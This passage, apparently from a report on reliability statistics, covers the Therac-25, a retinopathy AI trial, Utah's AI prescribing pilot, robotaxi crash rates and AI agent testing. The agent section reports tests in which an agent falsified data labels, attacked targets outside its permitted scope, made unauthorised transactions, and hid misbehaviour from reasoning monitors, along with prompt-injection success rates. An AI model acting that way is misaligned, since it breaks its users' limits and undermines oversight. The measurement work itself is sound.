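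The probability of this failure depended on how quickly people typed. The Therac-20 had the same error. A physicist in Chicago noticed that fuses on the machine there blew as often as three times a week when a new class of students started, then stopped blowing for months. The students made more typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, because the hardware interlocks kept the beam off. No single failure rate for that program would have been right for both the students and the experienced staff.

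The tiny probabilities may have been accurate for the hardware faults they covered, but they omitted nearly all of the risk, which makes this an extreme case of completeness uncertainty. The testing record couldn't have supported such low numbers either. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even with no failures, that many hours would only support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 900 per hour.

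A second estimate caused more direct harm. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it couldn't reproduce the fault, and redesigned the switch system. It then told hospitals that this improved the hazard rate by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. When a patient at Yakima developed strange burns that December, the staff looked for other causes, including the patient's heating pad. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff didn't believe the machine could have malfunctioned after such an improvement in safety. Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL had multiplied the switch's failure probability by those of other interlocks, again leaving out the software.

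AECL did include software in a later analysis, finished in 1988. According to Leveson and Turner's sidebar *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, AECL gave every software event the same failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, based on the machine's past performance. They compare this to using one rate for every possible failure of a car. AECL acknowledged in its report that the result depended heavily on this rate. The fault trees still showed where a single software error could injure a patient, and AECL added hardware interlocks there, which protect patients whatever the true software failure rate is.

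### Accuracy measured in a clinical trial

Unlike the Therac-25's software, diagnostic AI makes mistakes in ordinary use often enough for researchers to count them, so nobody has to assume that its failure probability is 1 or calculate that probability from a fault tree.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. A pivotal trial is the main study that a company submits to a regulator. This one enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, and compared the system's results with those of expert graders who had more detailed images. The main results come from 819 participants, of whom 198 had more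 than mild disease.

| Endpoint | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of people with the disease whom the system detects) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity (share of people without it whom the system clears) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Both results exceeded their targets, but the interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target, so the trial doesn't rule out a true sensitivity slightly under it. That interval is wider because it is based on only 198 people. The system produced a usable result for 96.1% of participants whose disease status the graders could determine.

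These numbers are much stronger than a fault tree's because the failure event, the exposure and the operating conditions are all explicit. They still need careful interpretation, because the share of cleared patients who have the disease depends on how common it is at the clinic. If 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease, about 1.5% of those the system clears have it. With the same accuracy, that share rises to about 4.5% if 25% of patients have the disease.

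The trial doesn't cover people already known to have retinopathy, and it doesn't cover other eye diseases that a specialist might have noticed during the same visit. It measured agreement with expert graders on one occasion, so it doesn't show how many patients later got treatment or kept their sight. A failure that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not have appeared among 819 people.

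A trial also tests one version of the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this partly through predetermined change control plans, which US law has provided for since December 2022. In its December 2024 final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The new version has to pass the tests in the plan, so those tests then matter more than the old trial.

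Many AI-enabled devices reach the US market without a trial like the one for IDx-DR. Manufacturers usually submit a premarket notification showing that their device is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on sale. The Therac-25 reached the market this way too. The comparison can be reasonable for a small change to a familiar device, but an older device's good record is weak evidence that a new device without the older one's hardware interlocks is safe.

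### Utah's first 500 patients

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. It lasts one year and covers only topical treatments, according to Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026). The pilot is one of three new AI pilots in the state, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026); the others cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

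Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a pilot in which physician oversight decreases in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

If the physicians find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. A rate of 0.6% would still mean 60 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients. The bounds assume that the physicians catch every error and that Nolla doesn't change the system during the review.

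The bounds say least about rare, severe harm.

| True rate of severe harm | Chance of seeing none in 500 patients | Cases to expect in 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1 |

Reviewing prescriptions may not reveal such harm. The physician sees what the system prescribed, but a bad reaction may come days later, and someone has to report it. Some errors will also cluster in patients with unusual conditions, and the first 500 cases may include none of these patients. The weekly sample adds evidence slowly. At 20 cases a week, a year without an error would give an upper bound on the error rate of about 0.3%.

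The restriction to topical acne treatments probably protects patients more than the first 500 reviews do. It limits the harm a wrong prescription can cause, even if the error rate is far higher than the rate estimated from the reviews. It helps less when the diagnosis is wrong, because a patient with a more serious skin disease could use a harmless cream for months without getting the treatment they need.

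## Automated vehicles: rates measured from miles driven

Driverless cars have covered enough miles on public roads for researchers to measure some of their failure rates directly, as crashes per mile. Operators compare these rates with the rate for human drivers. Car makers also set targets for how often electronic parts may fail, and some regulators suggest an acceptable rate of deaths. These figures describe different failure events, though they all look like small probabilities, so a car can meet its hardware target and still hit a pedestrian.

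### Targets for hardware

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that manufacturers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often cars are in situations where it could occur, and how well people could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding.

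The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as a chip burning out. Dangerous failures should occur less than once in 100 million hours at level D, and less than once in 10 million hours at levels B and C. The standard sets no such target for software. It addresses design faults by requiring stricter specification, testing and review at higher levels, much as the medical standards do.

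An automated vehicle's software can mistake a cyclist for a signpost even when the camera and computer work perfectly. ISO 26262 is of little use here because nothing has broken, but a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases. An invoice agent can likewise misread a bank account number while every component runs as built.

### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far automated cars would have to drive to prove themselves on the road. Their benchmark is the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. The number of miles *n* that the cars must drive without a death, for 95% confidence that they are no worse, comes from the same equation as the rule of three, (1 − 0.0000000109)^*n* = 0.05:

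*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

The 275 million miles is for the easiest case, in which nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Showing that the cars' death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers takes about 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rest on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That is a fair point in general, but the 275 million comes from an exact formula. The objection also matters little for the 5 billion, because a fleet that safe would have about 43 deaths over that distance, and the approximation works tolerably well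 above 30.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, with 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that the cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock treat that distance as a theoretical minimum, because real cars will have crashes that injure people. If the cars injured people as often as human drivers do, estimating their injury rate to within 20% would take about 125 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety for either deaths or injuries.

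Engineers had already met this limit in software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that if a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should give it an even chance of running for the same time again. Civil aircraft must keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion hours. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer with no prior opinion would first have to watch a billion of them, which is about 114,000 years. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours can give even odds of reaching a million only if they essentially believed before the test that the program would run that long.

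The difficulty remains even if developers fix each fault as it appears. The faults that cause errors most often show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

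The lowest failure probability that testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. Littlewood and Strigini's argument is often cited as proof that nobody can establish a probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, but their 2011 look back at the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denies that they set any such limit. Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible, but the simulator may be unrealistic, and the program that marks the results may be wrong.

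### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has the largest published record. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes, and include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

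| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The estimated 95% reduction is imprecise because it rests on only three crashes. An exact Poisson calculation, the method Waymo uses for its crash rates, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over this distance. If the human benchmark is right, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%, which is very large even at the low end.

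The reductions differ a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 expected at the human rate. It had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, a difference that could be due to chance.

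Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles in its cities for a significant result. Its total is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. The benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also covers all American roads, including the freeways that Waymo leaves out of its comparison, so it doesn't suit city streets.

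Results for a single city can also rest on little data. In a June update, Waymo (2026) reported no serious crashes in Atlanta over 5.4 million miles, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 30% of the time.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo's crash reports and police records count different crashes. US rules require Waymo to report even trivial contact, and in 41% of its reported crashes neither vehicle changed speed by as much as 1 mile an hour. Human drivers often don't call the police after a crash. Waymo's comparison therefore uses only outcomes that both sources record reasonably well, and adjusts the human figures.

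The human rate comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, on the kinds of street where Waymo operates. Waymo then weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most. Location makes a large difference, since the benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, in both its own rate and the human rate. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would nearly double Waymo's apparent crash rate relative to human drivers.

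The adjustment most open to dispute is for unreported injury crashes. Waymo raises the human crash rate using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. The estimate is national and has no confidence interval, and reporting may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, down from 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag-deployment or serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage slightly.

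A more basic criticism is that the average driver is too low a standard. The human rate includes crashes by drunk drivers, people looking at their phones, and people in old cars without automatic braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its service changes road safety as it is now, and that the average is the right comparison for that. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. So the age of the cars explains little of the gap. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

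Critics also point out that a robotaxi on its way to a pickup has no one inside who could be injured, which must lower the injury rate somewhat. But airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82%.

Waymo produced these numbers about its own product, but other researchers have checked parts of them. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. This reduction doesn't contradict Waymo's larger one, because IIHS counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt. Its analysts had to judge which crashes qualified, and they kept only 22% of the 736 that automated vehicles of all companies had on public roads. *Where ADS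 Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of using mileage. Its results match Waymo's pattern of fewer intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but a mix of types can't show how often crashes happen.

### Counting what was known before the road test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car's safety. In practice, engineers will have tested the car in simulation and checked its emergency systems long before it drives on public roads. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) show how to take this earlier evidence into account using conservative Bayesian inference.

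Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and revises it as results come in. Few assessors could defend such a distribution in detail, and when a test produces no failures, the invented details can determine the result. With the conservative method, the assessor makes only a limited statement that they can defend, then uses whichever prior distribution fits that statement and gives the least favourable result.

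Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and has no view about the other 10%. In the worst case, there is a 90% probability that the car is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% probability that it is very slightly more dangerous than a human driver. This is the worst case because testing would reveal a much more dangerous car sooner.

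The starting odds in favour of the safe car are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The clean miles therefore have to be 19/9, or about 2.1, times as likely with the safe car as with the dangerous one. The two death rates differ by about 1.08 per 100 million miles, so

e^(0.0000000108 × *n*) ≈ 2.1

which gives *n* ≈ 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. Zhao and colleagues also give the result for an assessor who starts with only 10% confidence, and the same formula supplies the other rows.

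| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

As the last row shows, someone who is already 95% confident needs no road test, so the argument is only as good as the reason for that starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from a simple safety system, separate from the machine-learning software, that engineers can verify by conventional means. The 95% here is a degree of belief about the car, unlike Kalra and Paddock's 95%, which describes the reliability of the test.

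The method can also be much stricter than the usual statistics. After 43 deaths, an assessor who started at 90% would need 79 billion miles to claim a rate 20% better than human drivers, compared with about 5 billion under Kalra and Paddock's approach. No number of miles without a death can support a claim better than the original target of 100 times safer.

Starting with 90% confidence that the invoice agent's error rate is below 1 in a million would reduce the number of error-free invoices needed to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 from about 30,000 to about 7,500. The vendor would have to explain where the 90% came from.

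Poor records can also make the calculation wrong. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides whether to override the car's driving software. The monitor can miss a danger or brake for no reason, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish the two. They find that even deliberately cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Versions, places and weather

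Waymo's crash rates pool every version of its software that has driven without a human driver. Pooling gives more data, and much of it comes from recent versions because the fleet is growing fast (more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026). But a pooled rate can't show that the latest update is safe.

A bad update would be noticed sooner if it increased common crashes than if it increased rare ones. Waymo drives over 4 million miles a week and, at its recorded rate, has about 11 injury crashes every four weeks. If an update doubled that rate, the company would probably notice within a month or two. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths happen about once every 23 weeks, so a doubling of that rate could go unnoticed for years.

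Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing a new version needs when an older version has already driven the 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the assessor had direct grounds for confidence in the old version and has only a comparison for the new one. An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), adds that a redesign after a fatal crash could make the earlier data obsolete.

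Waymo's rates describe surface streets in five places with no appreciable snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads that have been mapped in advance. The human benchmark comes from the same places, so the comparison is fair there, but it is little evidence of how the cars would perform in a new city such as Minneapolis in January. The benchmark also doesn't account for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages, and human drivers crash more late at night. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help in confusing situations, so the crash rate measures the cars and staff together and might change if the staffing did.

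Before each release, Waymo uses a safety case (a structured argument with supporting evidence) and a set of acceptance criteria to decide whether its cars are safe enough. It doesn't treat its driving record as proof that they are.

### What the law asks for

The European Union comes closest to setting a number in law. Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 1 death in 10 million hours of operation, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that figure equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well under half the American rate in 2013. To support the figure by driving alone, a fleet would need to drive 30 million hours, or about 750 million miles, without a death.

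Under UN Regulation No. 157, an automated lane keeping system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation doesn't set an accident rate. The numbers in its guidance describe a competent driver, used for comparison, who starts to brake 0.75 seconds after recognising a risk. Testers can compare a car with that driver in a simulated emergency, so they don't have to wait for data on fatal crashes.

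Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets no numerical safety standard. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. Waymo's published comparison is more relevant to the second aim than the first, because the human average it uses includes careless and drunk drivers.

In the United States, federal regulators require companies to report crashes but set no acceptable crash rate. IIHS notes that no national rule requires companies to report miles driven, and that other operators publish few mileage figures or none. Outsiders can count those operators' crashes but can't calculate a rate.

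## Failure rates measured by testing agents

Waymo can measure crash rates because its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles. A new AI agent has no such record, so its developer gives it tasks, counts how many go wrong and publishes a percentage. That percentage depends on which tasks the developer chose, how it ran the agent, and who or what graded the results.

### From a task set to a percentage

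OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such test. OpenAI started with coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept only tasks in which the agent had used at least one tool and whose conversation and files it could restore. The comparison covered 54,218 of these tasks.

OpenAI kept each conversation unchanged up to the final turn, then had GPT-6 Astra write a new final turn. Another language model simulated the tools' responses. To check how realistic the simulated runs were, OpenAI paired each with a real run and had a language model judge pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

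An AI monitor then read the agent's written reasoning and gave each final turn a severity level from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 final turns (0.063%) at level 3 and none at level 4. The previous version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 73 flags (0.135%).

The 0.063% is therefore the share of final turns that the monitor flagged as serious. It isn't a failure rate for whole tasks, because OpenAI didn't rerun the earlier turns. The severity threshold matters even more. The monitor flagged another 13.62% of tasks at level 1 or 2, so counting every flag would make the rate more than 200 times higher.

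A published percentage can also be an average over different kinds of task. In another OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra worked in email, browsing and sales software, on tasks that OpenAI had made difficult with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. With the default policy on when to ask the user for approval, 3.0% of outcomes were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for unauthorised transactions and 0.0% for destructive actions. The 4.3% is more relevant than the 3.0% to a company that wants an agent to pay invoices, though it still describes unusually difficult tasks.

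OpenAI also reports two results from outside testers. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave the agent difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation. In 2 of 500 runs, the agent attacked targets on the simulated internet, although the instructions ruled out internet access.

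| Test of GPT-6 Astra | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding work | Final turns flagged at severity 3 or above | 0.063% |
| Difficult office tasks | Misaligned outcomes | 3.0% |
| Apollo Research | Runs of one task with falsified labels | 0.17% |
| UK AISI | Runs with attacks outside the permitted scope | 0.4% |

These four rates are all for GPT-6 Astra, and the highest is nearly 50 times the lowest. Nobody should average them or treat any one of them as the agent's overall failure rate.

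### When some runs fail

The rule of three gives an upper bound only when a test has no failures. If there are failures, statisticians commonly use the Clopper-Pearson bound. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for tools that an agent relies on, such as a program that removes personal data from documents.

The bound is the failure rate *u* at which a result at least as good as the observed one would turn up only 5% of the time. For two failures in *n* runs, that means adding the chances of zero, one and two failures:

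(1 − *u*)^*n* + *n* × *u* × (1 − *u*)^(*n*−1) + ½ × *n* × (*n* − 1) × *u*² × (1 − *u*)^(*n*−2) = 0.05

For UK AISI's 500 runs, solving numerically gives *u* ≈ 1.25%. At that rate, the chances of zero, one and two failures are about 0.18%, 1.15% and 3.66%, which add up to about 5%. The bound is about three times the observed rate of 0.4%.

Many reports calculate error bars with the normal approximation, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed failure rate and *n* is the number of runs. For 2 failures in 500 runs, this gives −0.15% to 0.95%. A failure rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low, since the exact 95% interval is 0.05% to 1.44%. (This upper end is higher than the one-sided 95% bound of 1.25% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.) The approximation is inaccurate here because it assumes a symmetrical bell curve, and the distribution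 of failures is lopsided when the expected count is close to zero.

Here are the upper bounds that the two methods would give the invoice vendor after 3,000 test invoices.

| Wrong payments | Observed rate | Exact 95% upper bound | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% | 0.29% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% | 0.51% |

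The approximation is worst in the top row, where it would make a test with no failures look like proof that the agent never fails. The error is small when there are more failures. For OpenAI's 34 flags, the exact interval is 0.043% to 0.088% and the approximate one is 0.042% to 0.084%. Both intervals assume that the 54,218 tasks are independent, which is doubtful if many of them come from the same employees and the same code.

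### Many runs of one task

Apollo's 17 failures in 10,000 runs give an exact interval of about 0.10% to 0.27%. This interval applies only to one task with one set of instructions, and even a million more runs of that version wouldn't have shown how much the rate depends on the instructions. When Apollo added an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would cause, the agent falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, so the upper bound for that version is 0.015%.

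UK AISI found a similar effect. The agent went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, compared with 2 of 500 when they ruled it out.

Rewording a request without changing its meaning can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, then estimated how often other language models would comply. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of its 25 rewordings.

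Suppose the invoice vendor runs 300 invoices ten times each and gets 30 failures in 3,000 runs, a rate of 1%. If the vendor treats the runs as independent, the 95% interval is about 0.7% to 1.4%. But if the agent failed all ten runs on three invoices and none on the other 297, the vendor has effectively observed 3 failures among 300 invoices, and the interval widens to about 0.2% to 2.9%.

Most cases fall between these extremes. With *m* runs of each task, a common approximation for the effective number of independent runs is

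*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task. It is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if all runs of a task end the same way. With *ρ* = 0.5, the vendor's 3,000 runs are worth about 545. A simple remedy is to calculate a failure rate for each invoice first and base the error bars on how much those rates differ. If the vendor wants to know about new invoices, it would do better to run 3,000 different ones once each.

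### Graders that make mistakes

People can't read tens of thousands of agent runs, so developers usually have another language model grade them. That model can miss failures and flag good runs as failures.

Suppose the grader catches 70% of wrong payments, and it flags none in 3,000 tasks. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of *flagged* failures. Since the grader flags only 70% of failures, the bound on the true failure rate is 0.1%/0.7, or about 0.14%.

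False alarms have a larger effect when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the grader catches every failure but also flags 1% of good runs, the flagged rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A vendor who knows how often the grader errs can correct for it:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

However, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 0.9% instead of 1%, the same flagged rate implies a true rate of 0.2%, and if it is 1.1%, the implied true rate is zero.

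Having people check the flags is safer. A test of 3,000 runs would produce about 33 flags, 3 of them real failures, and a clerk could check them all in a day. This won't find the failures the grader misses, but the vendor can estimate its miss rate by planting known errors and counting how many it catches. If it catches 14 of 20, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 46% to 88%. If the true rate is 46%, the clean test of 3,000 invoices can only support an upper bound of 0.22% on the failure rate. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the agent's own.

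Grader error can also distort a comparison between two agents. GPT-6 Astra had about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the monitor relied on the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to reveal misbehaviour there. Concluding that serious failures halved assumes that the monitor was equally good at catching both agents' failures. If, hypothetically, it caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious failures and 40% of GPT-6 Astra's, the true counts would be about 91 and 85, and the improvement would almost disappear. However, GPT-6 Astra also did much better in tests that graded what the agents did.

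### From actions to whole tasks

A 0.1% failure rate per action gave the invoice agent a failure rate of about 2% over 20 actions. Over 100 actions, if failures are again independent, it is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

If failures aren't independent, the per-task failure rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. It is 0.1% if every action fails in 1 in 1,000 tasks, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the job, and no action fails in the rest. It is 10% if no task has more than one failure. Assuming independence gives 9.5%, which is close to the maximum, so the assumption is fairly cautious here.

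Assuming that failures are independent isn't cautious when harm requires several things to fail together, as with the two pumps in a nuclear plant. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that this assumption can severely understate risk when an agent chains tool calls, and they calculate upper bounds that hold whatever the correlations are. In one of their examples, an agent is about to send text based on two messages, one with a 45% chance of being sensitive and the other with a 25% chance. A filter that blocks any message above 50% would pass both. The chance that at least one is sensitive is about 59% if they are independent, but could be as high as 70% if they aren't.

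In attack tests, the independence formula can overestimate the chance that repeated attempts succeed. According to VentureBeat, a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model from February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time in one setting without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 98% after 20 attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The measured figure after 200 was 78.6%. Some scenarios were probably much easier to break than others, as in Anthropic's browser tests.

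The formula also ignores repairs. An agent may enter the wrong amount, notice the mismatch with the invoice and correct it before sending the money. If it repairs 80% of its errors in time, only 0.02% of actions leave a lasting error, and the chance over 100 actions falls to about 2%. But an agent can't repair a payment that has already left the bank, and one that has opened the wrong supplier's record may check the payment against that record and find nothing wrong. It may also carry an early mistake into every later step, which raises the failure rate of those steps.

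A tester who can grade whole tasks should do that instead of converting a per-action failure rate into a per-task one. When only a per-action rate is available, the deployer should at least ask whether it counts errors before or after repair.

### Giving risky cases more weight

Ordinary testing becomes impractical when failures are rare enough, as the mileage figures for automated cars showed. *Probabilistic Methods*, a UK AISI research agenda, adds that an AI system trying to evade human supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where supervision will fail, which small benchmarks would miss.

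One alternative is importance sampling, in which the tester deliberately runs more of the risky cases and then corrects for having done so. Suppose 1% of a company's invoices are handwritten. The vendor tests 1,500 handwritten invoices and 1,500 printed ones, and the agent gets 15 handwritten ones wrong and no printed ones. The raw failure rate is 0.5%, but weighting each type by its real share gives

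0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.01%

This is 1 in 10,000, the same as the vendor's claim, from only 3,000 tests. But clean printed invoices make up nearly all of the workload, and the 1,500 tested support an upper bound no lower than 0.2% on their failure rate. The method gives a good estimate only if failures are concentrated where the tester looked for them.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a more careful version for robots and vehicles. A statistical program learns where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies, and testers concentrate on cases near it. They also draw some cases from normal operation because the program may be wrong. In simulations of a car's cruise control and of a drone, this method gave tighter bounds on the failure probability than random testing did. DNV notes that these bounds still depend on a realistic simulator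 and an accurate description of normal operation.

### Estimating outputs that nobody has observed

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether such methods work on very small language models. The rare event was a particular token (a word or part of a word) becoming the most likely next one. The inputs were random strings of a specified kind, such as fragments of computer code. Wu and Hilton ran more than 4 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, too few to expect the rare event even once by chance.

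Their importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the token more likely. Each success counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1, where *p*(*x*) is the input's normal probability and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the altered sampling. For example, a success on an input that the search made 1,000 times more common counts as a thousandth of a success.

Another method can estimate the probability without finding any input that produces the token. It records the language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an output) for many inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 records become over 4 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

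Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling can fail to find any triggering input. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found on the same benchmark that importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. They also noticed that Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real assessor wouldn't have.

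Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If 1 in 10 cases gets through each stage, nine stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in a billion. The method generates artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. Its estimates were less biased than those of the older recombination method, but they varied more from token to token, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution of activations didn't match the real one. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates, the recombination method scored better because it tended to overestimate. A regulator worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it for the same reason.

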